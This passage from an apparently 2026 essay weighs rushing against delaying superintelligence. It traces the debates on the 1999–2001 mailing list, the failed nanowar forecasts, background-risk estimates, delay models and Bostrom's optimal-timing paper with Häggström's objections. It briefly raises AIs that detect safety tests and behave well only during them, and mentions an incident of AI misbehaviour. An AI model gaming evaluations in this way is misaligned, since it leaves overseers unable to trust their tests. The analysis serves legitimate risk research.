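Den Otter (1999) came closest to saying outright that no comparable danger was near. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, written in March 1999, he told Yudkowsky that he overestimated nanotechnology and conventional war, "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated superintelligence. Den Otter thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. He still thought the dumb technology was dangerous. A year later, in a message quoted in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wrote that advanced technologies would "probably kill us all sooner or later".

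Billy Brown doubted the danger. In December 1998 Yudkowsky told Brown he was in a hurry because grey goo would destroy the world within a few years if nuclear war did not do so first. Brown replied in *Singularity* (Brown, 1998) that he had never found grey goo plausible, since even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle. The following week, in *Challenge of Design Complexity* (Brown, 1998), he argued that nanotechnology would make manufacturing more like writing software. Engineers would still have to design each device before building it, and the complexity would overwhelm even the computers of 2020. He expected weapons researchers to produce limited machines and defences against them, with no group ever getting far ahead.

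By March 1999 Brown thought humanity had "a very good chance" of surviving even without an early seed AI, but he still favoured haste (Brown 1999). He thought a superintelligence was unlikely to harm people, and that more people would die of old age the longer it took to arrive. An argument for waiting requires Brown's confidence about nanotechnology and den Otter's fear of AI, but neither man held both views.

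In a November 1999 message, Brown suggested another way to deal with the danger (Brown, *NANO*). If a program could not improve itself explosively starting from below human intelligence, he wrote, people would face several decades of gradual change. The main risk would then be a society with immature nanotechnology, and the best protection would be to work directly on preventing nanowar.

Yudkowsky did not expect the world to stay free of both dangers for long. He told den Otter that the chance of a world with neither a superintelligence nor goo was "as close to zero as makes no difference" (Yudkowsky, 1999). He accepted that AI might well wipe people out, but argued that they would have to face that risk eventually and that facing it sooner left less chance of dying from something else (quoted in den Otter, 2000).

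People who agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger of nanotechnology could still reject his conclusion. John Marlow, another list member, called it "by far the biggest risk" he could see, with AI perhaps a close second. Yet he wanted nanotechnology because he expected almost limitless benefits from it, and opposed AI because he expected only disaster. Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Paradox* that he could not see any way of developing nanotechnology that did not end in a short war.

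### Waiting "until we're ready"

*Keeping AI at bay*, an exchange from April and May 2001, was the fullest debate about waiting. Leitl asked whether the enthusiasts for AI also let their children play "soccer on a minefield". He thought a non-negligible chance of disaster made the attempt a terrible idea, though he did not claim that disaster was certain. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that nobody could eliminate existential risk, only minimise it, and demanded to know how slowing down would do that.

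Leitl could not honestly give the simplest answer, that little else was likely to kill everyone in the meantime. In a message that Brown (1999) quoted, he had called people who dismissed the danger of grey goo "really scary" and asked for a "nano-CERT", modelled on the teams that respond to attacks on computer networks. His case for waiting therefore depended on what people would do with the time.

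Leitl (2001) told Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, that being ready meant becoming uploads indistinguishable from AIs. Leitl acknowledged that those who uploaded first might lose patience with everyone else, "in which case we're dead meat, too". The danger of his pause is harder to estimate than that of a ten-year pause, because his had no end date and the preparations might kill the people they were meant to protect.

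Anders Sandberg, then a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, had already questioned Leitl's assumption that software would improve suddenly. The next day, Sandberg (2001) added that in his experience artificial evolution worked well for specialised components but badly for complex, ill-defined problems. Evolved programs change by mutation, and a mutation rule that suits one problem may be useless for another, so he doubted that such programs would get steadily better at improving themselves. He had also seen no evidence that more computing power alone would produce more intelligent behaviour.

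Leitl (2001) jokingly called his own arguments "half-baked". He thought the evolution experiments had not gone further because researchers used tiny populations, ran too few generations and kept the mutation rule fixed, whereas living things had evolved better ways of evolving. But he conceded that getting started was hard and "might take several decades of hard work".

Damien Sullivan, another member, doubted that success would lead to a Singularity at all. Sullivan (2001) wrote that an evolved AI would be a "cryptic mess of intelligent code" and would have trouble understanding itself well enough to redesign itself. He also questioned the significance of a well-known circuit produced by artificial evolution, which was remarkably compact because it exploited odd electrical effects, but worked only within a small range of temperatures (Sullivan, 2001). Leitl (2001) replied that there would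 be a large population of these AIs, all modifying themselves and their hardware, and that people would soon become "side players".

Sullivan's description fits the AI of 2026 well, but his conclusion no longer follows, because a program can write code and test new training methods without understanding its own workings. Sandberg was right about algorithms but underrated computing power.

In 2001 these doubts weakened both sides. If evolved AI was several decades away, Leitl had more time to develop uploads and less reason to demand an immediate halt. Yudkowsky's opponents still had to show that the world would survive those decades without help from a superintelligence.

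### Why the nanowar did not come

Yudkowsky had expected a nanowar between 2003 and 2015. Those years passed without one, and nobody built the assembler that was supposed to make it possible. Zyvex, the company he had worried about, went on to sell laboratory instruments and materials strengthened with carbon nanotubes.

The best-known scientific objection came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material. If it could copy itself, sixty doublings would produce about 10¹⁸ assemblers, which together could make the same amount in less than a thousandth of a second. Both the promise and the danger therefore depended on assemblers that could copy themselves.

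Smalley argued that such machines were impossible because, to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom near the forming bond. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms, so too few would fit, and the atoms they held would often stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. He pointed out that ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, already build molecules by following instructions.

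In their final exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley objected that the chemistry of ribosomes needs water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would work without a liquid. Smalley had shown that such factories would require chemistry nobody had mastered, but he had not shown that they were impossible.

In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology. They found no evidence that self-replicating machines were likely in the foreseeable future, and told regulators to concentrate on questions such as whether tiny manufactured particles are harmful to inhale. A committee of the US National Research Council was more cautious in 2006, concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient Drexler's kind of manufacturing might become.

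Even supporters of molecular manufacturing had by then become less worried about grey goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), a first attempt to quantify the risk, Robert Freitas calculated how much heat the machines would give off as they consumed the living world. If they worked slowly enough to avoid early detection by their heat, they would need about twenty months to finish. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that free-roaming replicators were unnecessary, because a desktop factory could make products, including parts for another factory, while fixed in place and dependent on outside supplies of power, materials and instructions. Like Yudkowsky, they were more worried about people who would build weapons on purpose.

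Little of the money spent on nanotechnology went towards an assembler. The US government has put more than $40 billion into its National Nanotechnology Initiative since 2001, mostly for materials, electronics, medicine and instruments. Chemists have made some progress on machines that build molecules. In 2017 a group at the University of Manchester described a molecular "robot" of about 150 atoms that could make any of four products. But it worked in solution, controlled by chemicals the researchers added, and could not copy itself. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy reviewed Drexler's proposal in 2015 and found little agreement about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive.

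It is still unclear whether assemblers are impossible, extremely difficult or merely neglected. If Smalley was right, there was never any danger, though nobody could have known that in 1999. If Brown was right, the danger was real but much further away than Yudkowsky thought. If the main obstacle was lack of interest, governments and companies avoided the danger by spending their money on other things. In that case, a determined effort to build assemblers could bring the danger back, especially with help from more capable AI.

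### What a failed forecast proves

The absence of a nanowar does not show that there was no risk. Some of Yudkowsky's figures allowed a good chance that humanity would survive until superintelligence. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, and the same week he called how superintelligences would treat it a "fifty-fifty coinflip". Together these figures imply that humanity had at most a 60 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence and at least a 40 per cent chance of being destroyed first.

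An ironic retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, treats the remaining 70 per cent as his forecast of extinction from nanotechnology. But that figure must also include the risk from AI.

Suppose that in 1999 somebody gave equal credence to Yudkowsky's implied 40 per cent chance of extinction by 2020 and a sceptic's 1 per cent. The probability of surviving until 2020 was 60 per cent on the first view and 99 per cent on the second. Survival should therefore lower that person's confidence in Yudkowsky's view only from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent. Even this reduction may be too large, because if extinction had occurred, nobody would be left to observe it.

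The absence of an assembler is much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky. He put the chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 at 95 per cent, which left at most a 5 per cent chance that it would arrive later or never. If the sceptic had given that outcome an 80 per cent chance, someone who started out undecided between them should now give Yudkowsky's view only about a 6 per cent chance of being right. This discredits his timetable, and with it his main reason for hurrying, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous an assembler would have been.

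### The danger from everything else

Nanotechnology was only one of the things that might go wrong during a long delay. To judge the reply, we need an estimate of the background hazard, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than AI.

Natural disasters contribute very little to existential risk. Bostrom thought that, apart from rare impacts by comets or asteroids, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. Our species has lasted about 3,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in ten trillion. With a risk of one in 10,000 each century, it would have been about 74 per cent.

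There is no comparable record for human-made dangers, so researchers have to rely on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chances of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He gave engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers one chance in 30 each, and a group of other human-made dangers one in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each got one in 1,000. If the dangers are independent, his figures, including natural risks but excluding AI, come to about 9 per cent for the century.

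In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of short-term prediction, estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases were much lower than Ord's total, but those figures covered fewer causes and a narrower kind of disaster. The two groups also disagreed sharply with each other.

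| Estimate | Published figure | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 over a century | 0.03% |
| Ord, nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 over a century | 0.001% |
| Ord, all causes except AI, combined here | About 9% over a century | 0.09% |
| Specialists, engineered diseases and nuclear war | 1% and 0.55% by 2100 | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters, the same two causes | 0.01% and 0.074% by 2100 | 0.001% |

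Yudkowsky's implied 40 per cent chance of catastrophe before 2020 works out at about 2.4 per cent a year, more than twenty-five times the rate from Ord's figures. Over a twenty-year delay, the chance of catastrophe would be nearly 40 per cent at Yudkowsky's rate and less than 2 per cent at Ord's. All these numbers are estimates, but even those of Ord, who takes the danger seriously, give far less reason to hurry than Yudkowsky's did.

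The yearly rates also assume that the danger is spread evenly over the period, which may be wrong. When Ord reviewed his estimates in 2024, he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he gave no new figures. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could then spread through people, animals and plants. Mirror bacteria are probably the nearest modern equivalent of grey goo. The scientists thought they were at least ten years away and wanted researchers to stop before creating any.

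AI itself may increase the risk of other catastrophes. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, which further testing suggested it already could. Such an epidemic would fall far short of extinction. Still, the old argument held that AI had to arrive before other dangers struck, and here progress in AI makes one of those dangers more likely.

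### Whether AI was too distant to prepare for

Other sceptics thought the danger from AI was too remote to matter, and the record of failed forecasts supported them. In October 2000, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* (Leitl, 2000) quoted a list member, Andrew Lias, who said that AI researchers had "repeatedly embarrassed" themselves with over-confident dates, and that many outsiders therefore considered the field a joke. But Lias (2000) also thought it was just as dangerous to assume that such forecasts were too optimistic.

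The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made one of the best-known sceptical cases in his essay *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He accepted that computers were getting exponentially faster, but argued that software was not improving to match. It grew slower and more bloated as hardware improved, and large programs were still so brittle that small mistakes could make them fail. He joked that if superintelligent robots were about to take over, a Windows crash would probably save humanity.

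Lanier and Leitl agreed that software was bad. Lanier thought this would keep AI from arriving, while Leitl thought it left a huge amount of computing power idle for the first good program to use. Lanier was right that people could not write a mind line by line, but engineers now train AI on examples instead, which avoids much of the difficulty he described.

The members of the list also disagreed about how much hardware an AI would need. In November 1999, Brown thought that a trillion operations a second would match a human brain and that machines this fast already existed. The following September, Leitl (2000) doubted in *Why would AI want to be friendly?* that an ordinary personal computer could match more than a primitive insect. A machine as fast as Brown described would take about three million years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. This does not refute Brown, because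 running a trained model takes much less computation, but the computing power he thought would match a brain would not have been enough to create today's systems.

In 2000, the Singularity Institute expected its AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. That forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who refused to plan around it was right. The forecast in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) has held up much better. Bostrom argued only that machines might well reach human-level intelligence within half a century.

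Halfway through that period, the claim that AI is too distant to prepare for is no longer credible. By late 2026, AI agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations. AI still makes poor judgements in some kinds of research, and nobody has seen the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky predicted. But AI already does a growing share of the work of developing its successors.

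Even in 2000, a distant date for dangerous AI was a poor reason not to prepare. Suppose that making AI safe takes twenty years of research, and that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next hundred years. If the research starts immediately, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will finish too late. If it starts after thirty years, the chance is 50 per cent. If it starts only when a clear sign appears, ten years before the AI does, it will always finish ten years too late.

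Clear signs may not come even that early. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. If even the inventors could misjudge their own progress so badly, an expert consensus that AI is far away is limited reassurance.

But early preparation can be wasted. Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for a kind of machine that nobody has built, and he abandoned its approach within five years. Safety researchers in 2001 could not run experiments on language models, so a year of their work was probably worth much less than a year today. It would have been sensible to start with a few people, concentrate on problems likely to arise in many designs, and expand as the technology became clearer. Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard about a machine that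 learns the wrong goal was useful work of this kind, because the problem does not depend on how engineers build the machine.

This argument supports preparing early for advanced AI, not building it early. Anyone who began taking the problem seriously only when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 has had only four years to work on it. Researchers have learned a great deal in that time about how AI misbehaves, but the Mythos 5 incident showed that they still cannot reliably prevent it.

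## Weighing action against waiting in numbers

How long people can safely spend preparing for advanced AI depends on how quickly safety work makes it less dangerous, and on how likely something else is to kill everyone in the meantime. In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky made up numbers for this tradeoff to illustrate a mistake he thought his opponents were making. The numbers also make it easy to see what his own argument depended on.

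### The sums of 2001

On 30 April 2001, Yudkowsky told Leitl that "an emotional intolerance to existential risk leads to disaster". People with this intolerance will reject a guaranteed 20 per cent risk in favour of a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk. The gamble's total risk is 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 per cent, almost three times as high. Yudkowsky thought this was the mistake behind relinquishment. In his view, Joy saw risks of 20 and 60 per cent as equally total disasters, so even a 1 per cent chance of avoiding both seemed better than accepting either.

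In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky made the gamble worse, giving it an "alleged" 5 per cent chance of avoiding existential risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk. The overall risk was therefore 85.5 per cent, again compared with 20 per cent.

People do make this kind of mistake. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noted in 1979 that, if forced to play Russian roulette, most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to remove one of four, although either removal lowers the chance of death by one in six.

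But Joy and Leitl could disagree with Yudkowsky without making it. They only had to think that abstaining was more likely to work than he supposed, or that building AI was more dangerous. If a successful attempt to abstain removes the risk and a failed one leads to a 60 per cent risk, abstaining is safer than building AI at a 20 per cent risk when its chance of success is above 1 − 20/60, or about 67 per cent. If failure leads to a 90 per cent risk, the chance of success must be above 1 − 20/90, or about 78 per cent.

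| Risk if people build Friendly AI | Risk if abstaining fails | Chance of success above which abstaining is safer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 90% | 56% |
| 60% | 60% | Any chance at all |

In the first two rows, a ban needs a high chance of lasting to be worth trying, and nobody in the debate claimed that a worldwide ban had a two in three chance. Doubling the risk from Friendly AI greatly lowers the chance needed, but nobody in 2001 could measure that risk. The last row is close to Yudkowsky's present position, under which even a ban that will probably fail is worth trying.

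Both sums also assume that those who act will build superintelligence first, while those who abstain may fail. Suppose that the Singularity Institute had one chance in ten of building the first superintelligence, and that the risk was 20 per cent if it did and 60 per cent if somebody else did. The total risk if it tried would be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60, or 56 per cent, which is only slightly better than the 59.4 per cent from abstaining. A ban with a 7 per cent chance of success would be better still.

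In another respect, the sums understated the risk of abstention, because a world that gave up AI would still face nanotechnology. If a successful ban left a 10 per cent risk from everything else, the break-even point in the first row would rise from 67 to 80 per cent.

Leitl had another reason to reject the comparison, because he had asked for a delay, which can help without eliminating the risk. Suppose that ten years of work would cut Friendly AI's risk from 20 to 10 per cent, while other dangers had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone during those years. The total risk of waiting would be about 14.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for acting immediately. Yudkowsky's figures did not allow for this possibility, although elsewhere he gave reasons to think that delay would make matters worse.

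### A rule for launching an imperfect AI

In the questions and answers at the end of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky did consider shorter delays. Ideally, he wrote, a Friendly AI would be so plainly trustworthy before its launch that people would choose it over an uploaded human even if they had a working uploading device. He proposed "wisdom tournaments" to test it. The programmers would simulate the AI with half its mind shut down, its safeguards switched off, and false information and deliberate bugs added, then see whether it still made the right moral decisions.

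He accepted that people might have to launch something less impressive. His rule was that the difference in risk between "today's Friendly AI and tomorrow's Friendly AI" should be small compared with the risk of a worldwide disaster from military nanotechnology, biological warfare, unfriendly AI or any other cause. He applied the same test to the difference in risk between a Friendly AI and an upload.

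Suppose a team has an AI with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another year of work would reduce this to 8 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent chance of some other catastrophe during that year, launching now gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of survival, and waiting gives it about 87 per cent. If the chance of another catastrophe is half a per cent, waiting gives it nearly 92 per cent, and the team should keep working.

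Yudkowsky's wording is more cautious than this break-even test. He wanted the safety gained by waiting to be *small* relative to the other dangers, so a team that expected to gain two percentage points while facing a three-point risk from those dangers should probably still wait. But the rule can fail if a team applies it one step at a time, because research progresses unevenly. Suppose next year's work will produce no visible progress, but the following year's will cut the risk from 10 to 2 per cent. With a background hazard of 1 per cent a year, a team that looks only one year ahead will launch immediately and have a 90 per cent chance of survival, while one that looks two years ahead will wait and have a 96 per cent chance.

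Under this rule, the dangers of waiting also include the creation of unfriendly AI. A team that believed its rivals were reckless could therefore justify launching an AI it knew was quite dangerous.

### How long to wait

A simple model extends the comparison to any length of delay. Let *h* be the background hazard, *a* the risk of catastrophe if people launched the AI now, and *g* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk. After a wait of *T* years, the AI risk has fallen from its starting value *a₀* to

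a(T) = a₀ × e^(−gT),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−hT) × (1 − a(T)).

The first factor is the chance that nothing else strikes first, and the second is the chance that the AI turns out well. At any moment, safety work is raising the second factor at a yearly rate of *g* × *a*. The background hazard is meanwhile removing a fraction *h* of whatever chance remains, which costs *h* × (1 − *a*). Waiting therefore pays while

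g × a/(1 − a) > h.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. The left-hand side then starts at 5 per cent, so people should launch immediately if the background hazard is higher and wait if it is lower.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | None | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4% | About 9 years | 32% | 55% |
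| 1% | About 22 years | 17% | 67% |
| 0.1% | About 65 years | 2% | 92% |

The first row roughly matches a 70 per cent chance of extinction spread over 1999 to 2015, the most alarming reading of Yudkowsky's forecast of March 1999. If those had been the true odds, he would have been right to launch a machine with an even chance of killing everyone. The second row leaves out the danger from AI itself, which the 70 per cent included, and the best choice is then to wait about nine years. So even someone who accepted his fears about nanotechnology might not have needed to launch as fast as possible, provided that safety work reduced the risk by 5 per cent a year. In early 1999, Yudkowsky would have doubted that it could.

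If *g* is zero, waiting is never the better choice, however dangerous the AI is. A constant hazard will destroy humanity eventually, so even an AI with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone offers better odds than waiting for ever. This conclusion assumes that the hazard never falls. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every fifty years, humanity would have about a 93 per cent chance of escaping these other catastrophes for ever, and an AI would have to be very safe to improve on that.

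With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, a pause much shorter than the ideal sixty-five years still brings most of the benefit. The chance of survival rises from 50 per cent to about 80 per cent after twenty years of waiting and 86 per cent after thirty.

The model also assumes that one careful group decides when to launch. If rivals have a 5 per cent chance each year of launching an AI that is certain to kill everyone, the annual hazard rises from the background level of 0.1 per cent to 5.1 per cent. That is just enough to make the careful group launch at once, despite its own 50 per cent risk. But if the rivals' AI were no more dangerous than the group's, launching first would save nobody. Competition is therefore a reason to hurry only for a group that is safer than its competitors, though most groups probably believe they are safer.

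The rate of safety progress is unlikely to be constant either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which safety knowledge can lose value as AI becomes more capable. If it keeps half its value with each unit of AI progress, research completed three units before the dangerous system arrives keeps only an eighth. More capable AI may also make safety research more productive. Both effects favour a late pause over an early one, but pausing later leaves people less protected from the AI that comes before the pause.

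### Whose lives count

The model measures only humanity's chance of survival, so it doesn't count people who die of old age during a sixty-five-year wait. Bostrom has defended this way of counting and has also worked out what follows from rejecting it.

*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay, begins with what looks like an argument for extreme haste. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

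He then argued that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1 per cent of a billion. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this view, the loss from delay itself is negligible, and people should wait for as long as waiting makes survival more likely.

The essay applied this conclusion to people who want as many good lives as possible, no matter who lives them. Bostrom noted that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive today may die before the technology that could save them arrives.

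More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated that balance. He assumed that people alive today have an average of forty years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, he supposed, everyone would face only the yearly risk of death of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

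(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it also made life twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

In reply to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom wrote that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Without an operation, the patient may live for several months but faces a small, rising risk of death every day. The operation might kill the patient immediately or give them many more years. Whether and when to operate depends partly on how the patient feels about risk and whether a more skilful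 surgeon will soon be available.

The two papers reach such different conclusions largely because they use different background hazards. For humanity as a whole, the hazard is the yearly chance of extinction, perhaps 0.1 per cent. For a person with forty years to live, it is the chance of dying from any cause, which Bostrom set at 2.5 per cent a year. In the illustration above, where the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, his formula gives a best wait of about nine years for that person, instead of sixty-five for humanity. Ordinary death therefore gives existing people about as strong a reason to hurry as nanotechnology did on the milder reading of Yudkowsky's forecast, and unlike nanowar, it is certain unless medicine can prevent it.

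Some people who favour faster AI do not accept that extinction deserves special treatment. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging AI by a different framework from the one used for housing, medicine or even war, and identifies *Astronomical Waste* as the intellectual foundation of that practice. But a person can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and still treat extinction as unusually bad. Governments already count some costs to people not yet born when they plan for climate change or nuclear waste. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis must also address the harder question of how much weight those people should have.

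### Bostrom's later models

The 97 per cent figure assumes that the only options are launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considered cases in which people can wait while safety improves, and varied what they value. The best length of wait then depends heavily on the assumptions. The table below shows his results for an AI that starts with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds another.

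| Assumption | Best wait if the risk falls 1% a year | Best wait if the risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to someone who already has many | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. A better life after the launch favours haste, because launching earlier lets people reach it sooner. The last assumption makes people more cautious. Bostrom pointed out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

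When safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the best wait stays between about seven and eleven years. At 1 per cent a year, it jumps between no wait at all and almost three decades. Very rapid progress also shortens the wait, because the safety work is soon done. The wait is longest when the risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible.

Bostrom then divided the time before AGI is widely deployed into two periods, one before AGI exists and one after. He expected safety research to go unusually well just after AGI arrived, when researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. The best pause lasts 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and 6.3 years if it starts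 at 80 per cent.

After 1.3 years on this schedule, a 50 per cent risk has fallen only to about 26 per cent. Bostrom's calculation favours launching the AI at that point, with roughly a one in four chance of killing everyone, because the risk is now falling more slowly and people are dying in the meantime. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and put the background risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year, would continue the same pause for almost eighty years.

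Bostrom summed up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it. This depends on people being able to stop at the right moment. An AI that could rapidly improve itself might leave no time for a pause, and a company that has raced to AGI may have rivals only months behind. Bostrom acknowledged that the leading developers were too close together for any one of them to have much room to pause alone.

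He also considered what people could learn from safety tests. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent chance passes 90 per cent of the time, so one pass does little to tell them apart. Repeated tests are better at exposing a system that is almost certain to be deadly. People who can test should not fix a launch date in advance, because a string of passes would justify launching earlier and a string of failures would justify waiting. The model leaves out AIs that detect tests and behave well only during them. This is a serious omission, because recent models' outputs often mention being tested.

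The best date also differs from person to person. Old and sick people have the most to lose from a delay. Poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and might gain more from a successful one. Healthy young people can wait longer. If treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, everyone could wait longer. Bostrom suggested that if age-related decline fell by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch in fifty years' time.

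Bostrom attached large caveats to his analysis. He left the interests of future generations for later work, and he wrote that the analysis alone did not support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date and trying to change it could backfire. Besides the secrecy and build-up of computing power that other critics had warned of, he feared that a badly designed pause might shift research to the military or harden into a permanent ban. An early pause might also seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. Most of these are risks of clumsy restriction and leave open whether a well-designed pause would be worthwhile.

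### Objections to the surgery

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had admired Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk, and the paper shocked him. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objected first that Bostrom's paper left out future people, whom Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to bring into the discussion. Bostrom had said he was only exploring one point of view, but Häggström argued that a writer chooses which point of view to publish first, and that a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the promised sequel.

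The comparison with surgery works much better for one person than for humanity. Each of us has a fatal condition, but humanity will survive without the operation, in the sense that about twice as many people are born each day as die. If the operation fails, it kills everyone alive and prevents all future births.

Häggström also doubted that existing people want what Bostrom assumed in his calculations. He thought most would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with a 95, 20 or even 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, and would find the offer absurd. Many people alive now also care about people who are not yet born, because they want their grandchildren to flourish or humanity to continue.

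Giving some weight to such wishes lowers the acceptable risk, by an amount that depends on how people value very long lives. Someone who regards 1,400 years as only three times as good as forty should accept a risk of up to 67 per cent in a choice between launching now and never. If they also value humanity's survival as much as their own forty years, the limit falls to 50 per cent. If they value it nine times as much, the limit falls to about 17 per cent. These are still high risks, so people would need either a strong concern for the future or Häggström's scepticism about the value of extra centuries to reach the answer he expects most of them to give.

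Häggström's last objection was about consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds are, and Bostrom's paper did not discuss who should agree to the launch. Häggström conceded that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asked instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is reasonable for a decision that could kill everybody. It would not remove the conflict between generations, because a healthy majority could still vote for a delay that people who are dying would not survive.

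Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not endorse the paper's point of view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a sound moral view and so was worth examining separately. Similarly, a patient who makes the final decision may still want someone to calculate the odds. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

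One critic in the same discussion asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They too were going to die, so they would have staked the whole human future on any faint hope of immortality. Another pointed out that Bostrom had treated other routes to longer life as a side issue and had not estimated how likely they were. If medicine has a good chance of curing ageing within forty years without superintelligence, taking the risk of building superintelligence looks much less attractive.

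The simplest model also leaves out how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom said in a footnote that the risk could be read as the expected share of the population killed by the launch. The 97 per cent limit would then permit a launch that was certain to kill about 97 people in every hundred and give the rest 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as in the original gamble, but almost anyone would call this mass murder. A high average is evidently not enough to make a policy acceptable, so defenders of the original gamble have to explain why exposing everyone to the same risk is better.

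### Invented probabilities and enormous stakes

Häggström had long worried about Bostrom's arithmetic. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about the prospect of politicians taking this literally.

But such large stakes can make almost any project look worthwhile. If 10²³ people could live around the stars of the supercluster at any one time, and each lived for a century, about 10³⁰ people could live there over a billion years. A project with one chance in 10²⁰ of preventing extinction would then save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. Nobody can tell whether a project's chance of success is one in 10²⁰ or one in 10³⁰, or rule out that it is equally likely to *cause* extinction. People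 could use the same calculation to justify a crash programme to build AI before nanotechnology, or a war to stop others from building it, depending on the probabilities they made up.

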